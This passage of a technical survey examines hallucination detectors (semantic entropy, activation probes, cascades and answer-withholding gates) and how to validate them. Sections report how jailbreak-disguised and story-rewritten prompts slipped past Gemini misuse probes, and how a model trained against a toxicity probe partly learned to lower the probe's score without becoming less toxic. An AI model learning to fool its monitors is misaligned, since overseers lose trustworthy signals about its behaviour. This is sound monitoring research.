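Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Connecticut?" ten times. Seven answers name Hartford in various wordings, two name New Haven and one names Bridgeport. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers named the same city and 2.30 if each named a different one.

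Sampling extra answers takes more compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian estimate that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. A *semantic entropy probe*, once deployed, needs no sampling. This linear probe uses activations to predict whether semantic entropy is high or low. Its training labels come from the model's own samples, so nobody has to fact-check the answers. But it learns to predict disagreement among sampled answers rather than error, and distribution shift can make it unreliable, as it can any other probe.

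Semantic entropy probes do badly on long text. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.87 for these probes on short answers, but only 0.48 to 0.58 on long factual ones. One likely reason is that two long answers rarely have exactly the same meaning, even when both are correct.

### Errors that the model repeats

Sampling several answers to a question reveals an error only when the answers differ. If the correct answer is Hartford but all ten samples name New Haven, semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten named Hartford. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy as detecting a subset of hallucinations, known as confabulations.

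A probe responds only to the differences in activations that separated right from wrong answers in its training data, so a probe trained on invented court cases could miss false rulings attributed to real cases. Sampling ten answers to the same question might catch these errors if the answers give different rulings.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested both kinds of detector on repeated errors. They called a wrong answer *self-consistent* if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's original answer. They built separate sets of self-consistent errors and errors that varied, using trivia and science questions and four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table averages AUROC over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

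| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The score of 0.46 follows almost entirely from the definition. If every error in a set has an entropy of 0, no correct answer can have a lower one, so AUROC can't exceed 0.5. The probes' scores are more informative. Probes also do worse on self-consistent errors, and the drop is larger on an unfamiliar dataset. The only errors in these probes' training data were self-consistent ones, so a probe trained on an ordinary mixture of errors might do worse.

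Self-consistent errors may also become a larger share of all errors as models improve. In Tan and colleagues' comparison of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) show in *HACK* that a model can be certain and wrong even when it knows the right answer. They first found trivia questions that a model consistently answers correctly when asked directly, then reworded the prompts until it made mistakes. They put the frequency of these high-certainty errors at 9% to 43% across their settings, though the figure depends on the threshold for high certainty.

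One test of whether the models had the knowledge was to shift their activations in a direction meant to make answers more factual. This reduced hallucinations by up to 22% on questions the models had seemed to know and by less than 8% on the others. Some existing methods for reducing hallucinations worked well on average but failed disproportionately on the high-certainty errors. A probe trained specifically on these errors did only 1% to 5% better than the general methods.

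Errors that a system repeats across samples can make up most of its mistakes. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake et al., 2026) sampled ten answers per question on most of its seven datasets. It grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings. Among the questions that produced hallucinations, the share whose samples all fell into one group ranged from 39% on ambiguous trivia to 99% on financial summaries. The 99% may partly reflect crude grouping, because two summaries with different figures can have very similar embeddings. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored 0.492 on the summaries, while a version that keeps degrees of similarity scored 0.750.

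Token probabilities catch some of the errors that sampling misses. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the single-group questions with hallucinated answers had lower token uncertainty than the median correctly answered question. An uninformative score would give about 50%, so token uncertainty did not help on the worst dataset.

### Semantic entropy with a correctness probe

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a probe combined with output-based uncertainty. It tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.2, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral) on TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the multiple-choice options). From each dataset, it used 700 questions for training, 150 for choosing thresholds and 150 for testing.

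Their probe reads the last token before the answer begins and estimates the probability p that the answer will be correct. A logistic regression then combines it with an uncertainty score u:

risk = σ(a·u + b·(1 − p) + c)

Training determines the weights a and b and the constant c. The experiments used three measures for u: semantic entropy from ten samples, a semantic entropy probe, and the average improbability of the answer's tokens.

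With Qwen on TriviaQA, many answers had a semantic entropy of 0, some right and some wrong, and the probe often gave the wrong ones higher risk scores. A useful combination needs this pattern, but the overall results are less favourable. The table compares the AUROC of semantic entropy alone with that of the combination.

| Model | TriviaQA, entropy | TriviaQA, both | BioASQ, entropy | BioASQ, both | MedicalQA, entropy | MedicalQA, both |
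|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.863 | 0.737 | 0.702 | 0.688 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.910 | 0.717 | 0.722 | 0.648 | 0.681 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.777 | 0.761 | 0.701 | 0.789 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.796 | 0.811 | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.628 |

Combining the probe with semantic entropy beat the probe alone in all twelve cases but beat semantic entropy alone in only five. With the two uncertainty scores that need less compute, combining helped in 19 of 24 comparisons. Phillips and colleagues write that combining improves AUROC consistently, which is fair for those two scores but not for semantic entropy. Most of the differences in the table are also small compared with the sampling uncertainty from 150 test questions.

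A combination that does worse than one of its inputs has probably given too much weight to the other. Here the regression learned its weights from the same 700 answers used to train the probe, and a probe looks more accurate on its training data than on new answers. Phillips and colleagues call this a mild bias, but it could be larger. Fitting the weights on answers the probe hadn't trained on would show how much it matters.

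They also tested each score as a gate for deciding which answers to release. For target error rates from 5% to 30%, they chose the most lenient threshold that met the target on the 150 calibration answers, then measured the error rate among released test answers. The table gives the average distance from the target, in percentage points, across the four models.

| Score | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
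|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 8.4 | 10.9 | 41.1 |
| Probe | 6.1 | 21.5 | 49.1 |
| Both | 5.3 | 15.6 | 49.4 |

TriviaQA was the only dataset on which the combination came closest to the target. On BioASQ, the whole difference between the combination and semantic entropy comes from Qwen. The study's main example of a benefit is Ministral on BioASQ, where the entropy-based scores couldn't reach a low error rate without withholding nearly every answer. Adding the probe cut the average miss from 18.7 to 7.0 points for token probabilities, but only from 7.1 to 6.1 for semantic entropy.

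MedicalQA was too hard for any of these gates. The models got 77% to 83% of its questions wrong. The measure also inflates the misses by scoring a gate that withholds everything as if it had released everything. Some sampling error is unavoidable with so few answers. If a gate releases 75 answers and 15% are wrong, the standard error of that rate is about 4 percentage points.

All of these tests are in-distribution, because each probe, set of weights and threshold came from the same dataset as the test questions. Phillips and colleagues do not claim any guarantee under distribution shift. Both signals also depend more on the question than on the particular answer, because the probe uses activations from before the answer is generated and semantic entropy is computed from separately sampled answers. The combination therefore mainly identifies difficult questions, as do the question-only probes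 of Yao and colleagues.

### Combinations tested on another dataset

Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, put the uncertainty signal inside the probe's input. Their detector, HaMI, multiplies the answer's activations h by a factor that depends on P, the share of sampled answers with the same meaning:

h′ = (1 + λP)h

With λ set to 1, the method multiplies an answer's activations by 1.5 if the answer matches three of six samples, and by 2 if it matches all six. A small network then scores every token, and the method averages roughly the top tenth of the scores.

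HaMI was trained on one of four question-answering datasets and tested on the others, using Llama-3.1-8B. Its average AUROC on each new dataset was at most 4.5% lower than when it was trained on that dataset. It was also 7% to 9% higher than the average AUROC of SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's detector. This is one of the best transfer results for any hallucination detector, although all four datasets have short answers and share a prompt format and a labelling method.

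The test doesn't show how much the uncertainty signal contributed, because it leaves out the version of HaMI without that signal. Semantic entropy, which measures agreement between samples, needs no training, so a detector that relied heavily on it could transfer well even if its trained part failed. HaMI's largest drop was on BioASQ, where its AUROC must have been about 0.79, compared with 0.757 for semantic entropy alone. The trained part, which requires labels and access to activations, therefore added perhaps 0.03 or 0.04 on unfamiliar data.

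When test data resembles the training data, a better probe may make sampling unnecessary. Fujikawa and Sato built a detector that reads every token of a single answer and keeps the highest value of each learned feature. Averaged over four datasets, it scored 0.866, 0.897 and 0.900 on three models, against 0.877, 0.889 and 0.885 for HaMI. It checked thousands of answers per second, while HaMI with its sampling checked fewer than one. Those scores come from training and testing on the same dataset, where a trained probe has its greatest advantage, so they don't show whether sampling is worth the extra computation after a shift.

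Tan and colleagues instead combined the model's own probe with a probe on a second model, used as an observer:

score = (1 − λ) × first probe + λ × second probe

The rationale for adding a second model is that models rarely share the same self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. When probes were transferred between trivia and science questions, adding the second model raised average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83.

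Part of that gain comes from using a better second model. In one test without a dataset change, the best value of λ for a 72-billion-parameter second model was 1, so the first model's probe had no influence. With 3-billion-parameter second models, the combined score beat both of its parts, which is better evidence that two models detect different errors. The paper doesn't make clear whether the answers used to choose λ in the transfer tests came from the old dataset or the new one, and an operator without labels for the new data would have only the old labels.

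### Three ways to combine two detectors

The simplest rule for combining the detectors raises an alarm if either one does. Suppose a probe misses 30% of hallucinations and semantic entropy misses 40%. If the misses are independent, the rule misses 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%. If they overlap as much as possible, semantic entropy misses everything the probe misses, and the rule misses 30%. Real detectors probably fall between these extremes, because semantic entropy misses nearly all self-consistent errors and probes also miss more of those than of other errors.

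The rule also combines the detectors' false alarms. If each detector flags 10% of correct answers, the rule flags 19% when the false alarms are independent and 20% when they never overlap. To keep the total at 10%, each detector could flag only about 5% of correct answers, which lowers its recall. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, the rule would then catch about 77% of hallucinations when misses are independent, compared with 70% for the probe alone at the same false-positive rate. If the misses overlap as much as possible, the rule would catch only 57%, and the operator would do better to use the probe alone.

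A learned combination, such as the regression above, can raise an alarm when both scores are moderately high, even if neither would trigger one alone. But its weights reflect how reliable each detector was on the training data. If each score separates right from wrong answers by 1.5 standard deviations and the two vary independently within each class, each has an AUROC of 0.86 and their sum has 0.93. If a shift then reduces the probe to chance, the old weights still count it equally, and the sum falls to 0.77, below the 0.86 of semantic entropy alone.

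A cascade uses the second detector only on some answers. Pawar and colleagues tried one that uses semantic entropy when the samples disagree and a classifier on token probabilities when they all agree, which is when sampling gives no information. They compared it with a learned combination of both signals. The learned combination did best in nearly half of their tests and the cascade rarely did, but the datasets had only 30 to 200 examples each. The cascade's two scores also have different scales, because entropy can exceed 2 while the classifier's probability can't exceed 1. A single threshold therefore treats the two groups of answers differently.

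### The Gemini cascade

The best-documented cascade with an activation probe detects misuse, not hallucination. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built it to identify requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe on Gemini's activations scores each prompt, and two thresholds decide what happens:

- At or below the lower threshold, the system accepts the prompt.
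- At or above the upper threshold, it flags the prompt.
- Between them, it asks a second language model to decide.

At its best setting, the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that the cascade beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. That figure probably comes from a setting that sent fewer prompts to Flash, because sending 8% of average-length prompts would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending all of them.

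The test data differed from the training and validation data, so the experiment tested performance under distribution shift. The probe and Flash made different mistakes. The probe missed 2.4% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. On attacks rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Most of the error bars overlap, and the best setting came from comparing results on the test data, which an operator can't do in advance. Beyond that setting, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error. The error is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks, and a hallucination gate might need very different weights.

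The second check is harder to provide for hallucinations because it may require a document search. A second model working from memory could share the first model's misconceptions, although the low overlap that Tan and colleagues found suggests that a model from another developer would share fewer.

Even a perfect second check can't catch a hallucinated answer that the probe scores below the lower threshold, because the system releases that answer without running the check. Shift can make this much more common without affecting how the probe ranks answers. Suppose correct answers' scores form a bell curve centred on 0 and hallucinated answers' scores form one centred on 1.8, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the cascade refers answers scoring between 0.5 and 2 to the second check. It releases 10% of hallucinations unchecked. If a model update lowers every score by 1, AUROC stays the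 same, but the cascade now releases 38% of hallucinations unchecked. It also refers only 7% of correct answers instead of 29%, so it uses less compute while missing more hallucinations.

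## Trials of monitors as gates and reports from deployed probes

Most of the experiments so far scored answers without changing them. Two trials used a hallucination probe to stop or rewrite answers, though only on test prompts. Companies have also put activation probes into live products, but the documented probes are designed to detect cyber misuse or personal data.

### Stopping at the first suspicious token

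Obeso and colleagues tested a gate on Llama-3.3-70B using SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions. They used a probe with adapters, trained with a penalty for changing the model's normal output. The system abstained as soon as any token's score exceeded a threshold.

Without the gate, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the threshold made the attempted answers more accurate, but the model attempted fewer questions. Obeso and colleagues conclude that meaningfully reducing hallucinations means losing about half of the correct answers, and that the method isn't reliable enough for production.

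On 1,000 questions, the ungated model would give about 800 answers, at most 240 of them correct. If the gate withheld half of the correct answers, 120 would remain. The gate would also have to withhold 440 of the 560 wrong answers (79%) for even half of the released answers to be right. The user would then get 240 answers to the 1,000 questions.

The gate's precision on SimpleQA is also inflated because most of the model's answers there are wrong. At a 5% hallucination rate, a gate with the same recall and false-positive rate would withhold 475 correct answers and about 40 wrong ones out of 1,000 answers. Correct answers to easier questions would probably get lower scores, so the gate might withhold fewer correct ones than this.

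The trial covers a range of thresholds, which shows the available trade-offs but not how well a threshold chosen in advance would work. Comparing this gate with another requires the same answer rate for both. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first hallucinates far less often, mainly because it rarely answers.

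A threshold chosen on short answers would also be too low for long ones. If each token of a correct answer had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering the gate, a 20-token answer would have a 2% chance of a false alarm and a 500-token answer a 39% chance. The threshold therefore has to limit false alarms over the whole answer. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) does this for a detector that checks a model's behaviour at 31 points during generation. With the cumulative false-positive rate capped at 30%, the detector caught 66% to 88% of hallucinations on three question-answering datasets.

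### Asking the model to correct itself

A gate can also prompt the model to reconsider a claim instead of withholding the answer. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built such a system at Goodfire, an interpretability company, using Gemma-3-12B-IT. One probe finds factual claims in the answer, and another estimates whether each is false. If the second probe's score exceeds 0.7, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct the claim. The model had been trained with reinforcement learning to respond well to these prompts.

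The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 in validation. In the trial, the monitor caught 56% of hallucinated claims, with a precision of 85%. By then, the probes were reading the further-trained model, and the second probe was scoring claims located by the first probe instead of by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had labelled the data. A detector with an AUROC of 0.94 would catch about 56% of hallucinated claims at a 2% false-positive rate if its scores formed two bell curves of equal width, so the trial result doesn't prove that the second probe's ranking got worse. Measuring its AUROC under the trial's conditions would show whether it did.

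The model corrected 22% of the hallucinations that the monitor caught, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. This resolved about a third of all the hallucinations it still produced. These repairs account for only 13 percentage points of the headline 58% reduction. Another 10 points came from the training itself. The remaining 35 came from placing the corrections in the answer as the model wrote it, after which the model made fewer errors in the rest of the text.

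Editing the answer also changes the text the monitor reads next. The average number of claims per answer fell from 63.6 to 59.1, and in rare cases repeated interventions made the answer degenerate. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so mistakes common to both could make the system look better than it is.

### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the most detailed account of probes built for production. Their findings informed the deployment of probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, but the published error rates come from test sets, not live traffic. These probes screen users' prompts for cyber misuse and are not applied to the model's answers.

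Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on much longer ones as well. The harmless long prompts, made mostly of computer code, averaged over 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averages its token scores missed 99% of the harmful long prompts. Its score for a prompt of n tokens is:

score = (1/n) × Σ w·hⱼ

Suppose the probe flags a prompt when its average token score is above 0. Ordinary tokens score −1, and a harmful request contains 20 tokens that score 9 each. In a 100-token prompt, the average is (20 × 9 − 80)/100 = 1, so the probe flags it. In a 100,000-token prompt, the same request leaves the average at −0.998, so the probe misses it.

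Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution, because the maximum is 9 in both prompts. But a longer prompt contains more harmless tokens that could score high by chance. If one harmless token in a million passes the threshold, independently of the others, a 500-token prompt has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance.

Among the designs in the table, MultiMax uses several sets of weights, called heads, and adds up the highest token score from each. The rolling-window design takes a learned weighted average of the scores in every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average. The overall error covers every test set and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

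| Design | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmful long prompts missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| Rolling window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |

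The rolling window works better because one stray token can't raise a ten-token average much, while a request that spans many tokens can. The 20-head MultiMax probe flagged only 1.1% of ordinary short prompts but 82% of harmless long ones, so a developer who tested it without long prompts would have had little warning of the problem.

Training on long prompts gave a slightly lower overall error than the rolling window but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. An automated search over about 2,500 designs found another probe that handled long prompts well after training only on short ones. Its overall error was 2.5%, which Kramár and colleagues couldn't reliably distinguish from the rolling-window probe's. The choice of design also affected error far more than the choice of random seed. Switching from the averaging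 linear probe to the best design lowered the error of a typical seed by about 3.9 percentage points, while picking the best of 100 seeds typically lowered it by 0.3 points.

### What carries over to hallucination monitors

The same pooling arithmetic applies to any monitor that combines token scores. Rathmayr and colleagues average activations over the whole response, so one unsupported sentence in a long summary could be diluted. They note that they haven't tested long contexts; the longest test input in RAGTruth fills only about two-thirds of their 4,096-token limit. Scoring each claim separately can partly avoid the problem, and it suits hallucination monitoring because a long answer with one false date can still be mostly useful. But a gate that withholds the whole answer still has to combine those scores.

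The error rates don't carry over to hallucination monitors. Experts labelled many of the Gemini prompts as harmful or harmless from the request itself, whereas the label for an answer depends on facts outside the text. The base rates also differ. If one long prompt in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of the rolling-window probe's alarms would be correct, given its 97% recall and 1.2% false-positive rate. If 10% of outputs were hallucinated, the same rates would give a precision of about 90%, but no hallucination probe on long text comes close to those rates.

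The choice of probe also depends on how harmful each type of error is. An older design based on a moving average missed an average of 7% of harmful prompts across five test sets, compared with 17% for the rolling-window probe. Its overall error was higher because it raised many more false alarms, which Kramár and colleagues weighted heavily. A medical assistant for which a missed error is worse than an unnecessary "I don't know" might need a different probe from the one that suits Gemini.

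### Other reports from products

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, uses probes to find personal data in messages to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* explains that the developers couldn't train on real users' data for privacy reasons, so they trained the probes on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones. Probes on sparse-autoencoder features lost less recall under this shift than probes on raw activations. A smaller text classifier, fine-tuned for the task, matched or beat them. The system splits messages into 128-token chunks, partly because activations grow larger as the context gets longer, which can make probes unreliable.

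Some products check for hallucinations from the text alone. vLLM (2025), a project that develops software for running language models, describes a pipeline called HaluGate. A text classifier first identifies which prompts need fact-checking, so creative writing and code skip the slower detector. This saves time when many prompts aren't factual, but answers to misclassified factual prompts go unchecked.

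*MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its developers audited 2,989 answers with Lynx-70B, a language model built to detect hallucinations. Precision was only 36% to 57%, partly because Lynx also flagged refusals and incomplete answers. The developers had GPT-5 re-read every flagged answer and counted only contradictions and unsupported additions. A gate that relied on Lynx alone would have withheld refusals, which may contain no false claims.

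As of October 2026, no laboratory or company appears to have published error rates for an activation-based hallucination probe that gates live answers. The closest evidence comes from the offline trials by Obeso and colleagues and by Prasad and colleagues.

### Withheld answers that nobody checks

Once a gate is running, users can report errors only in the answers they see. If the operator also labels only released answers, those labels give biased estimates of the monitor's performance. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this problem, called *selective labels*, to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A similar problem in medicine, *verification bias*, occurs when only patients selected for a definitive test get a confirmed diagnosis.

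The monitor from the earlier examples has 70% recall at a 10% false-positive rate. Given 1,000 answers, of which 300 are hallucinated, it withholds 280 and releases 720. Only 90 of the released answers are wrong, so an operator who labels only released answers would put the hallucination rate at 12.5% instead of 30%. They couldn't calculate precision or recall, since the monitor passed every labelled answer. The measured AUROC would also be lower. If the scores form two bell curves of equal width, it is 0.90 on all answers but about 0.80 on the released ones, because the gate has removed the errors that were easiest to rank.

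*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) found a similar effect in simulations of clinical models whose alerts caused labels to go missing. Apparent performance fell by up to 20%, which could lead a team to scrap a working model, according to the paper.

Retraining on released answers can make a monitor worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with a deliberately extreme example. In a version adapted to a gate, 90% of answers are legal, 10% are trivia and all are correct, but the gate withholds every legal answer. The labelled data then contain only correct trivia answers. Increasing the weight in a single-weight model fits those answers better, but also raises the probability it assigns to legal answers being wrong. Retraining pushes the weight to one end of its permitted range, while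 training on the full data would push it to the other. A more flexible model might not fail this badly, but it would still have no labels showing that the legal answers were correct.

The operator can correct this by also checking a random sample of withheld answers and weighting each label by the inverse of the answer's chance of being sampled. If the operator checks half of the 280 withheld answers and a tenth of the 720 released ones, each withheld answer's label counts twice and each released answer's label counts ten times. On average, the checks find 105 hallucinations among the withheld answers and 9 among the released ones, which gives the correct total of 105 × 2 + 9 × 10 = 300.

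Reviewers can check the answers a gate withholds without showing them to users, unlike lenders, who never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. The exception is a gate that stops an answer partway through, as in the design that *LEMON* formalises, because the rest is never generated. In that case, the operator can let a random sample of stopped answers finish in the background so that reviewers can check them.

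*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports a check of this kind on Qwen3-8B, which had learned to abstain when its evidence was weak. When the researchers forced it to answer the questions it had declined, it got 10.9% right, compared with 53.8% of the questions it chose to answer. The abstentions were well targeted, though about one in nine withheld a correct answer. The model itself decided when to abstain, so a probe-based gate would need its own check.

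### Training a model against its monitor

Developers may want to use a monitor's scores to train the model to hallucinate less. This training changes the activations the monitor reads, and the model may learn to lower the monitor's score without becoming more accurate. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tested two ways of training a small model, Gemma-3-1B, against a probe for toxic language.

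The first method generated five responses to each prompt and trained the model to prefer the one with the lowest probe score over the one with the highest. Toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe still had an AUROC of 0.977. A held-out probe, which played no part in the training, scored 0.938. When a text classifier chose the preferred responses instead, held-out probes fell to 0.866, and newly trained probes reached only 0.770. Training without a probe therefore lowered probe AUROC more than training on one. The experiment used one random seed, and few toxic responses remained, so these differences may be mostly noise.

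The second method added the probe's score to the training loss, which lets training alter the activations directly. The probes used in training then scored 0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974 after training without the penalty, while toxicity fell only from 38% to 35%. Wehner and Fritz interpreted this as partial evasion. Probes retrained on the updated model scored 0.957 to 0.973, so the activations still contained the signal.

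Prasad and colleagues made evasion harder by running their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't earn more reward by changing its own activations. It could still have learned to write text that the probes scored wrongly. But the share of hallucinations that the model properly fixed or retracted, as judged by Gemini, rose during training, which suggests that it mostly learned the intended behaviour. Prasad and colleagues caution that longer training could change this.

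A monitor's recall can also fall even if the model isn't evading it. Suppose a model produces 300 hallucinations per 1,000 answers and the monitor catches 210 of them. If training removes 80% of the errors that the monitor catches and none of the others, 132 hallucinations remain, of which the monitor catches 42. The model is much more accurate, but the monitor's recall has dropped from 70% to 32%.

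## How much validation to require before a monitor withholds answers

Nobody has published error rates for a live hallucination monitor that withholds answers, so a team that wants to run one has to gather its own evidence. Researchers disagree about how much it needs before starting. Medical guidance tends to be strict. For example, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends that software for choosing heart drugs be tested on patients from other places and periods, then run without showing clinicians its predictions, before it influences any treatment. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, show why this caution can be warranted. Their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants would need kidney surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 on new patients, where it flagged every kidney.

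Some engineers accept earlier use when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes a detector that checks an AI agent system's reports for internal errors presented as real findings. Once active, it can lower a report's quality score and alert a person, and changing one setting turns this off. Wu activated it after 26 days without an alarm, although it hadn't yet caught a real error, arguing that waiting indefinitely for it to catch one is also a bias. It raised no alarms in the next 12 observed days either, so its precision in use is still unknown.

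Wu's detector never withholds a report, so it is a precedent for the early deployment of warnings but not of gates that withhold answers. Switching off a gate also doesn't help users whose answers it has already withheld. The two positions are therefore compatible if the required evidence depends on whether an alarm issues a warning or withholds an answer.

### Matching the evidence to the action

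Suppose a wrong answer does 10 units of harm if it reaches the user unmarked. A warning prevents half of that harm on average, because some readers ignore it, and a needless warning does 0.5 units of harm. Sending an answer to a slower check that is always right counts as 1 unit of harm, and withholding a correct answer counts as 6. These values are invented to show how a monitor's benefit depends on the action it triggers. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 answers, compared with having no monitor. The first two columns use the earlier monitor, with 70% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. The last column assumes that the monitor has dropped to chance and flags 10% of all answers.

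| Action | Working monitor, 30% hallucination rate | Working monitor, 3% rate | Monitor at chance, 3% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotate | +1,015 | +57 | −34 |
| Reroute to a check | +1,820 | +92 | −70 |
| Withhold | +1,680 | −372 | −552 |

At the 3% rate, withholding does more harm than good even though the monitor is as accurate as it was in testing. If the monitor fails, withholding does about eight times as much harm as rerouting and sixteen times as much as annotating. A team can therefore start annotating on modest evidence, but it should know the monitor's error rates and the hallucination rate in its own traffic before withholding anything.

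Different assumptions about harm could reverse this. If a wrong answer did 100 units of harm, as it might in a medical setting, withholding at the 3% rate would bring a net benefit of 1,518 units, despite a precision of only 18%. Annotation may also carry a risk, because readers could trust unmarked text more than they would without a monitor.

Teams can decide how much each type of error matters before choosing a threshold. For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. *SECUREVENT* (2026), on security monitoring for systems that exchange streams of events, recommends tying the response to the detector's confidence, so that low-confidence alarms only add information for operators, while high-confidence ones can slow or quarantine traffic.

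### Tests that researchers recommend

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every hallucination detector with a crude rule based on the training data and with a simple linear probe. The first comparison would reveal whether the detector relies on shortcuts, such as recognising the type of task, and the second shows whether a more complicated method is worth using. They also recommend testing on a dataset not used in training or tuning, which would catch a detector that had learned the peculiarities of one benchmark.

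Another check from Dubanowska and colleagues is whether a detector that scores a statement as true also scores its negation as false. They cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that negating the test sentences reduced the accuracy of SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's detector, to chance. Dubanowska and colleagues also suggest asking a detector to highlight the incorrect part of an answer. A monitor that had only learned to recognise difficult questions would probably fail this test.

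A monitor could pass a second public benchmark and fail in a company's product, or the reverse, so the benchmark is only a screening test. Deciding whether the monitor should withhold answers requires labelled examples from the product itself. Dubanowska and colleagues suggest limiting detectors to specific, clearly defined kinds of hallucination, which would also make this validation easier.

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend measuring the false-positive rate on traffic like that in deployment, and recall separately for each type of attack. Measuring false positives this way would catch thresholds that drift on real traffic, and separate recall figures would reveal gaps that an average hides. With a threshold set to flag 5% of harmless real-user prompts, the MTK detector caught 57% of attacks on Llama-2, averaged over twelve types. It caught only 11% of one type that adds a specially designed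 suffix to the prompt, although its AUROC on that type was 0.94, because the threshold was just above most of those attacks' scores. Lowering the threshold enough to raise the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% would have caught all of those attacks.

A hallucination monitor could have similar gaps in performance between languages, or between types of error such as invented citations, wrong dates and false relations between real people. Checking each group separately would reveal these gaps, but only for groups that someone had thought to define.

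Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on one kind of data and tested them on another. The ordinary prompts in the validation set, used to choose thresholds, were unrelated to coding, while those in the test set were all about coding. Only the test set included very long prompts. Testing this way can reveal thresholds that suit only the data used to choose them. But if a team redesigns its monitor after seeing the test results, it needs new test data because the old set has influenced the design.

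### How many answers to label

To estimate a recall of R to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a team needs about this many hallucinated outputs:

n = 1.96² × R(1 − R) / m²

Estimating a recall of 70% to within 10 percentage points requires 81 hallucinated outputs. Finding that many takes about 270 random outputs if 30% are hallucinated, and about 2,700 if 3% are. At the 3% rate, measuring recall equally well for each of five equally common kinds of error would take about 13,500.

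Precision takes much less labeling to measure, because the team only has to label flagged outputs. At a precision of 18%, labeling 57 of them would give the same 10-point margin. However, measuring precision alone would not show how many hallucinations the monitor missed.

The formula also assumes that outputs are independent, but the monitor may miss several false dates in the same biography for the same reason. If each answer contributes eight hallucinated entities and the monitor's results on them have a correlation of 0.2, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.2, or 2.4, from 81 to about 194.

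*Stratified sampling* can reduce the work. The team groups outputs by the monitor's score, labels a random sample from each group, and reweights the labels as it does when auditing withheld answers. The example below uses 10,000 answers with a 3% hallucination rate. Its unflagged groups are roughly what the monitor would produce if its scores formed two bell curves of equal width.

| Score group | Answers | Fraction labelled | Hallucinations found | Estimated total |
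|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,180 | 1 in 3 | 70 | 210 |
| Just below the threshold | 2,080 | 1 in 3 | 20 | 60 |
| Well below the threshold | 6,740 | 1 in 6 | 5 | 30 |

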